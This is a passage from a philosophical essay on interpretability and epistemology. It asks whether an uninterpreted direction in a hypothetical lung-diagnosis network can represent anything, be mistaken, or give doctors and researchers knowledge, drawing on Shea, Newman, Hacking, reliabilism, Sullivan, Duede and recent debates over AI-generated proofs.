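Mistakes in behaviour are easier to recognise than mistakes in representation. Shea notes that researchers can often see an animal hesitate or do something harmful before they know what it has misrepresented. Similarly, doctors may know that a diagnosis was wrong before they know what the network misrepresented. Changing the score of direction 417 until the diagnosis comes out right would do little to show that the mistake came from that direction, because lowering any score that raises the predicted probability of disease will help to correct a false alarm.

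A fairer test would set the replacement score in advance. Researchers could scan patients again on another machine the same day and replace the first scan's score on direction 417 with the second scan's. If this corrected the diagnosis much more often than replacing scores on other directions in the same way, direction 417 would be involved in the mistake. Even then, it might have correctly represented the scanner, and later layers might have processed that information incorrectly.

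Shea's theory answers this in principle by tying a state's content to whichever relation to the world explains how the system succeeds at what evolution or learning shaped it to do. If high scores helped the network during training because they correlated with inflamed lungs, a high score for healthy lungs is an error. To test this explanation, researchers could retrain the network on scans from only one type of machine. If a matching direction reappeared, differences between scanner types could not explain its usefulness in the retrained network.

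Shea's theory explains what gives a state its content, not how anyone finds out what that content is. If the theory is right, an untranslatable representation can have a definite meaning and can be wrong. But researchers who cannot state its content will find it very hard to show that the representation is wrong in any particular case.

Some accounts do not require a possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's third criterion redundant for its own purposes. According to Yetman, a state is a representation if it carries information, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to what the state represents, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The behaviour need not succeed. For example, a traveller who always reads a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still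 a map of Toronto. Researchers using these conditions would not need to identify errors, but they would still need some idea of what the state represents to decide which behaviour is related to it.

### Meaning from a network's geometry

Direction 417 might instead get its meaning from its relations to the network's other representations. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that what a point in a network's activation space represents depends on its position relative to other points. For example, a network that recognises faces may place similar faces near each other, and on his view a point represents a particular face because of where it lies in this arrangement. A representation could have this kind of content even if nobody had a word for it.

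Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that such contents cannot be compared across networks. Another network may have a different number of neurons, and none of them need match a neuron in the first, so the networks have no common space in which to measure how close two points are. They also raised a worry about holism, which Shea describes. If all of a representation's relations to others help to fix its content, a change anywhere changes the content of every representation. Two people with slightly different beliefs about dogs would then have different concepts of dogs and of everything else.

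Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied with an experiment in which they trained small networks to name colours from measurements of the light that colour samples reflect. The networks differed in how they received these measurements and in how many hidden neurons they had. Within each network, Laakso and Cottrell calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of samples, then checked how well these distances correlated with those in another network.

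For example, suppose a network with two neurons places red at (0, 0), orange at (3, 0) and blue at (3, 4). The distances are 3 from red to orange, 4 from orange to blue and 5 from red to blue. A network with three neurons places the same colors at (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (1, 9, 7), so the distances are 6, 8 and 10. The two sets of distances correlate perfectly, although the networks have different numbers of neurons. Laakso and Cottrell found high correlations between many of their networks, including ones with different inputs and sizes. Churchland used their method to answer Fodor and Lepore. Recent comparisons of how separately trained networks arrange the same inputs use a similar idea.

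The experiment shows that one can compare networks without matching their neurons, even when their representations differ slightly. But it does not show that the geometry of a representation determines what it represents. Three towns could also lie 3, 4 and 5 miles apart, but the points in the first network do not represent towns. Laakso and Cottrell could compare the networks because they knew which sample had produced each activation. So the light from the samples, and not just the shape the points form, connects the points to colours.

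### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes Newman's theorem that relations with any given structure can be found among the members of any collection, provided it has the right number of members. If we knew only the world's structure, we would therefore know nothing about it except how many things it contains.

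Any set of objects can be given the same structure as another set of the same size by defining a suitable relation between its members. Suppose three macaques are ranked, and each is assigned a coffee cup. We can define a relation that holds between two cups whenever the first cup's macaque outranks the second's. The cups then have the same structure as the macaques, although nothing about the cups has changed. Shea says the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond in the same way to the towns, mountains and rivers of India. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues gives a similar reason to be wary of unrestricted matching. It shows that flexible enough maps can match any algorithm to a network that solves the task.

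The objection is strongest against a vague claim. In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz (2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other have a given structure, which is trivial. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between things, which is far from trivial. According to *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, Russell's own reply also restricts which relations count.

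Shea restricts the relations to those the system uses. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so one can define a relation between the calls that matches this order. But the monkeys do not respond to this relation, so the calls do not represent height.

In rats, by contrast, some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, each become active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. When a rat is about to move, these cells can become active in a sequence that matches the route it will take. Shea supposes that the rat compares several such sequences and follows the shortest. If so, later processing responds to which cells activate one another, and this helps the rat because it corresponds to which places are close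 together. The match therefore requires both that processing in the brain be sensitive to the relation between the cells and that the relation between the places matter for what the rat is doing.

For direction 417 to have a meaning, later layers must respond systematically to higher and lower scores, and the scores must vary with a condition of the lungs that helps explain the network's accurate predictions. A match between the order of patients' scores and the order of something in their lungs is not enough, because some such match can always be constructed. Researchers can test the first requirement by intervening on the scores. The second is harder to test, though the experiments with two scanners and a drug would provide some evidence even before anyone could name the condition.

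### What manipulation can show

Interventions on a network are sometimes convincing in a way that correlations are not, and the philosopher Ian Hacking gave a reason for this in 1983. He had heard about an experiment in which physicists changed the electric charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He concluded that if you can spray them, they are real. He thought electrons were real because physicists could use them reliably to investigate something else, and that experimenting on them would not have been enough.

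This suits unnamed structures because scientists can be right that a thing exists while having the wrong theory of it. Physicists could keep believing in electrons while their theories of electrons changed. Similarly, researchers might set direction 417 to different values to learn how a later layer works. If the results were specific and repeatable, they would have good reason to believe the direction is real, even if they couldn't interpret it.

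Changing the network's behavior by manipulating a direction is weak evidence that the network uses that direction, since large pushes along random directions and the misleading patch in GPT-2 also had effects. Hacking's argument therefore applies only if the direction varies over ordinary inputs and this variation affects what the network does.

Even then, it supports only the claim that the vehicle exists. Electrons are real, but spraying them does not make them about anything. Researchers could use direction 417 for years to study the rest of the network and would still have to examine patients to find out whether the direction is about lungs.

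## Whether verified but unfamiliar representations are knowledge

Suppose researchers examine the patients and direction 417 passes every test, but nobody can say what it represents. Somebody now seems to know something new about lung disease, but it is not obvious who. The network computes the scores, but it may not be capable of knowing anything. The researchers know that the scores predict illness but not why, and lung specialists in general can use the result without being able to explain it.

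### What knowledge requires

On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. To know that a patient has a disease, a doctor must believe it, have good reason to believe it, and be right. Most philosophers now think these conditions are not enough. Someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true belief and a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right, but does not know the time. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) therefore mentions justified true belief plus some further condition. Direction 417 could produce the same kind of luck. If it tracks portable scanners, and a patient scanned on one happens to have inflamed lungs, a doctor who relies on it will make the right diagnosis by accident.

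The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compares this to making coffee. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

Reliabilism does not require people to know that the process that produced a belief is reliable. If direction 417 is a reliable guide, a doctor who used it before anyone had tested it could have gained knowledge from it. Later tests would only give people a reason to think that the doctor had that knowledge.

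Other philosophers care more about understanding. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Testimony alone can give someone knowledge, but not understanding. For example, a student can learn from a good teacher that the moon causes the tides, but to understand this, the student must also see how the moon's pull could produce two high tides a day.

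### What researchers can know about a numbered direction

The imaginary five-year study, with 12 cases of lung disease among 100 high scorers and 4 among 100 similar people, is not enough for knowledge. Even if the score did not predict lung disease, the 16 cases would split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time. If a study ten times as large found 120 cases among 1,000 high scorers and 40 among 1,000 similar people, chance would be a very poor explanation. The researchers could then know that people who score in the top tenth on direction 417 are about three times as likely as similar people to develop lung disease within five years.

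Every concept in that statement is familiar, because "direction 417" is only a label for a direction in the network. The researchers believe the statement, have good evidence for it, and are right. They can know it without interpreting the direction, just as a hotel guest can know that key 417 opens a door without knowing how the lock works.

But they do not know what the high scorers have in common, so they have to test the score in children or on a new scanner to find out whether it works. They also cannot tell whether lowering a patient's score would help the patient. Doctors who know how smoke damages the lungs can answer many such questions without a new study. For example, they can expect smoke from a cooking fire to be harmful too.

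The researchers' belief also does not contain the distinction that the direction encodes. A customs officer may know that a sniffer dog's bark indicates explosives without being able to recognise the smell. Similarly, the researchers know a fact about an unfamiliar representation and can state it using only concepts they already had.

Researchers' existing theories may make the direction hard to interpret, regardless of how the network works. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) discusses this problem for models that learn without labels. To translate their output into scientific concepts, researchers may need to make theoretical assumptions about the subject they are using the model to understand. If doctors interpret direction 417 using the current classification of lung diseases, they will tend to match it to a category in that classification, even if the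 direction is useful because it captures something the classification gets wrong.

### Whether the network knows anything

The justified true belief account of knowledge and process reliabilism both require a knower to have beliefs. A thermometer reliably indicates the temperature but has no beliefs, so only the person who reads it comes to know the temperature. If networks also have no beliefs, they have no knowledge on either account, however accurate their representations are.

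In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) doubt that current AI systems have beliefs in the full sense. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) go much further, arguing that language models track patterns in text and have no representations of the world. They describe a model as taking a random walk through possible next tokens, and argue that nothing in this process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one.

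That last claim is too strong. Othello-GPT represents the state of the board, though it received only lists of moves. The random-walk description covers how a model picks a token once it has a probability for each one, but not how it computes those probabilities. A model could use an accurate representation of the world to compute them.

But a representation isn't necessarily a belief. People can use a belief for many purposes, including ones they didn't have in mind when they formed it. If you believe that a bridge is closed, you can change your route, warn a friend or explain why you are late. The Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues trained did not rely on the board in this way when they learned new tasks. Direction 417 may affect only a single prediction, which would make it more like a thermometer reading than a belief.

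Some writers use "knowledge" in a less demanding sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that some networks contain explanatory knowledge, and cite the modular addition network as an example. A textbook also contains knowledge in this sense, though it doesn't know anything. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of knowing how to do something. It argues that deep learning produces this kind of knowledge but, because networks are opaque, does not generally produce knowledge with a rationale. This fits AlphaZero quite well, since it plays chess very well but gives no reasons for its moves. However, knowing how is an ability of the whole system, so it would be odd to say that one direction in AlphaZero knows how to play chess.

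### Computational reliabilism

People form beliefs based on networks' outputs, whether or not the networks know anything. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally trust machine learning because it usually works, which is an unstated form of reliabilism. Durán and Formanek turn this attitude into a theory, computational reliabilism, which they first developed for computer simulations.

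They start from a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. A large simulation has far too many steps for anyone to check, so if belief in its results required checking them all, nobody could be justified in believing them. Durán and Formanek answer that the belief is justified if the simulation is a reliable process. Unlike Goldman, they also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking it reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

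- **Verification and validation:** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** Researchers check whether models built in different ways give the same result. For example, one group compared two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
- **Track record:** Researchers consider where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
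- **Expert knowledge:** Specialists judge the method and its results. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

None of these requires naming what a network represents, so researchers could collect most of them for direction 417. The five-year study is a form of validation, and finding the direction in networks trained by different methods is a form of robustness analysis. Expert knowledge would be the hardest to collect, because specialists cannot say whether it makes sense for an unidentified condition to predict lung disease. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that experts check AI predictions against real outcomes instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards.

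*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against confusing reliability with accuracy on a test. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, so the first result was not mere memorisation. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. Describing the network's internal workings would not have helped, since the features that produced a classification cannot show that it is true.

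A reliabilist may not be able to say this. If the network identified criminals almost everywhere, beliefs based on it would come from a reliable process, regardless of what anyone thought about the link between faces and crime. Durán has a better reply, which is that a reliable process must do well across an appropriate range of cases, and success on one collection of photographs is poor evidence that the network does.

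Even an accurate classifier can be an unreliable source of beliefs. Suppose a network correctly classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of other people, and 1 person in 100 is a criminal. Among 10,000 people, it flags 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others. Someone who believes that each flagged person is a criminal will be wrong 84% of the time.

The same is true of direction 417. A doctor who concludes from a high score that a patient has about three times the usual risk is right, and forms that belief through a reliable process. Concluding that the patient will fall ill is not reliable, because only 12% of high scorers do.

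This supports one of Schmidt and Blatt's objections to computational reliabilism. They argue that reliability belongs to the whole process that leads to a belief, including the person's part in it. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. They also argue that how reliable a process must be depends on the stakes. Tripled risk may be enough reason to offer a patient another scan, but not to remove part of a lung.

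Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, objects that an account of an artefact's reliability must include its internal features. A track record is little help in predicting how a system will perform after a hospital buys a new scanner, but knowing what direction 417 responds to might help. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which defends a version of computational reliabilism, claims only that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to act on a system's outputs, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn. That is a sensible standard for direction 417, because nobody can predict which change in the hospital will make it unreliable.

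### Sullivan on evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty. People often assume instead that nobody can learn much about the world from a model they do not understand.

A model can be transparent without explaining a real phenomenon. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind. The board became segregated even though only about 30% of a coin's neighbours had to match it. The rules are easy to follow, but the model showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that such preferences affect where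 people move.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Melanoma:** One network identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- **Future illness:** A network called Deep Patient predicts diseases, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. It can suggest hypotheses about disease, but people need other evidence to confirm them.
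- **Sexual orientation:** A third network guessed people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women on a test that compared one gay and one straight person. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such pictures, which hormones before birth do not explain.

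The three networks differed in how informative they were. If opacity were the main obstacle, they should have been about equally uninformative, so this is a good argument that opacity is not the whole problem. The argument also fits the distinction between claims about a model and claims about the world.

However, people often find out that the link is bad by inspecting the network. Sullivan mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Researchers can discover this by checking which parts of a picture the classifier relies on. In later work, Sullivan says that the link depends on the higher-level features a model relies on, not on the details of how it works. Nobody can describe those features for direction 417. Researchers can gather evidence that links its scores to illness, but they do not know which condition of the lungs to link it to.

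Sullivan's claim also depends on what counts as understanding. The melanoma network may help a doctor understand why a mole needs a biopsy, but it does not explain why the mole became cancerous. If understanding requires an explanation of the disease itself, a well-supported link is not enough.

### Using an opaque network to discover and to justify

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that scientists often avoid the problem by using a network only to find an idea and justifying the idea in some other way. Philosophers have long distinguished how people arrive at a claim from what justifies accepting it. August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but other chemists accepted it because of the evidence.

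Duede's main example is about knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that they calculate by algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, where guessing would score 25%, so there was probably a connection to find. They then checked which measurements affected its predictions most. Three stood out, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, which they called the slope. Their first conjecture about it failed in some unusual cases, but after revising it they proved that every knot K of a certain kind satisfies

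|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature and c is a constant. The other two terms describe the volume of the space around the knot and roughly how narrow that space gets. The proof does not involve the network, so its validity does not depend on where the idea came from.

In another case, a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than the existing theory did. The network scored 0.85 and the theory 0.583, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede argues that geophysicists could then justify an improved theory by the usual standards of their field, without showing that the network represents any of the three quantities.

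This is a good description of how unfamiliar representations could lead to knowledge, but in both cases the knowledge ended up in human terms. If direction 417 led doctors to discover a form of inflammation, they would justify their claims by examining lung tissue and would no longer need the direction. If every attempt to interpret it failed, the prediction itself would be the only claim left to justify.

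Duede is stricter about such predictions than Durán and Formanek. Duede says that success on new data usually falls short of what a science demands, and that nobody has established another way to justify the outputs of opaque networks. This standard seems too strict for medicine. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, note that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and that they still use lithium this way. If large studies in different hospitals kept finding that high scorers had triple the risk, doctors would be justified in believing it.

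Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that the network's opacity did not matter for the knot theorem because there was a proof, but that most sciences have no equivalent and need other ways to check claims from AI. People accept claims from colleagues whose brains are also opaque, but they can question those colleagues, who have reputations to lose. Mo proposes detailed records of how AI systems do research as a partial substitute.

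### Proofs that nobody understands yet

In 2026, verified mathematical results began to appear faster than people could understand them. Heidari and Mohseni describe a large set of AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October, many with versions for Lean, a proof checker. Proof checkers are programs that confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. They can give mathematicians excellent reason to believe a theorem before any of them knows why it is true. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to the testimony of a reliable source.

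The four-colour theorem is a precedent. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than any person could, and mathematicians argued about whether this was really a proof. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand it. An AI system's proof may have no overall strategy that anyone can recognise.

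On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement on AI's role in the subject. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, reproduces it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accepted that AI can now solve major open problems but objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. They regard solving a problem as a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. According to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they also said that an AI system's ideas cannot truly come alive unless mathematicians develop them and fit them into the rest of the subject. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, likewise calls the expansion of human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

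In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Many people may have to work together to understand what an AI system produces, and Nguyen does not think this is necessarily a problem.

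Heidari and Mohseni propose tracking which findings are verified and which are also understood. They call a finding verified if people have checked it by methods their field accepts, and understood if members of the field can also explain, defend and challenge it. Researchers who report a result found by AI would state whether anyone can explain why it holds, and those who later rely on an unexplained result would say so. Funders would pay people to turn verified findings into understood ones, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm. People could use the verified findings in the meantime.

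The labels "verified" and "not understood" would suit the result about triple risk, but they do not suit direction 417 itself, because a direction in a network is not a claim. A proof checker certifies a theorem that somebody has stated, and people can often understand the statement without the proof. A child can understand the statement of the four-colour theorem, for example, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Only a claim about the direction can be verified, and a claim about what its scores predict is different from a claim about what it represents.

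The comparison also makes verification look more final than it is for a direction. A correct proof stays correct, but a direction's predictions can fail when a hospital buys new scanners. People who want to understand a theorem can also study its proof, which is an argument in terms mathematicians have already defined. The five-year study does not explain why high scorers fall ill, so anyone who wants to understand the result has to find an explanation elsewhere.

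### Three cases

The accounts differ on whether the modular addition circuit, a concept from AlphaZero and direction 417 count as knowledge. The first two are real, but direction 417 is hypothetical. Its entries in the table apply if the larger imaginary study succeeded and nobody has explained the result.

| Account | Modular addition circuit | AlphaZero concept | Direction 417 |
|---|---|---|---|
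| Justified true belief | Researchers know that the network places numbers on circles. They disagree about some later steps. | Researchers know that the vector separates preferred from rejected lines of play. They are less sure what it says about chess. | Researchers know that high scorers have about triple the risk. They have no justified belief about what the score represents. |
| Process reliabilism | The network is a reliable guide to sums, and anyone can check them. | AlphaZero's choices are a reliable guide to good moves. Nobody has shown this for one concept alone. | The score is a reliable guide to risk in similar patients, but not to who will fall ill. |
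| Computational reliabilism | Exact answers make indirect evidence of reliability almost unnecessary. | AlphaZero's record is excellent, but it belongs to the whole program. | Validation and robustness tests support the claim about risk. Expert knowledge adds little. |
| Sullivan's link | The subject is arithmetic, so no link to physical events is needed. | Players can test the plans by playing them out. | Evidence links the score to illness, but not to any condition of the lungs. |
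| Duede's distinction | The network suggested a method, and trigonometry shows why it works. | The concept can suggest plans, which players justify by analysis. | The score can suggest hypotheses. The claim about risk needs its own justification. |
| Understanding | People can explain the circles and apply the formula to other numbers. | Some players may be able to use the concept, but nobody has fully explained it. | Nobody can explain why high scorers fall ill. |

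The AlphaZero concept is the hardest to classify. The trial had no control group, so it could not establish that the grandmasters learned the concept. If they did, they can recognise a suitable position and find the plan themselves, which researchers with only the vector cannot do. This ability is close to Ryle's knowing how, and a player could have it before anyone could state what the positions have in common.

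Radiologists who had learned to pick out high scorers by eye, and could teach others to do it, would have reached the same stage with direction 417. They would no longer depend on the network, which is part of what Heidari and Mohseni mean by understanding. But Heidari and Mohseni also require people to be able to explain a claim, and the radiologists could not yet do that. A community can divide this work among its members, so no one person has to grasp everything, but dividing it does not help if the explanation is missing. A statistician could defend the study, an engineer could describe the network and a radiologist could identify the high scorers, but none of them could say why the high scorers fall ill.
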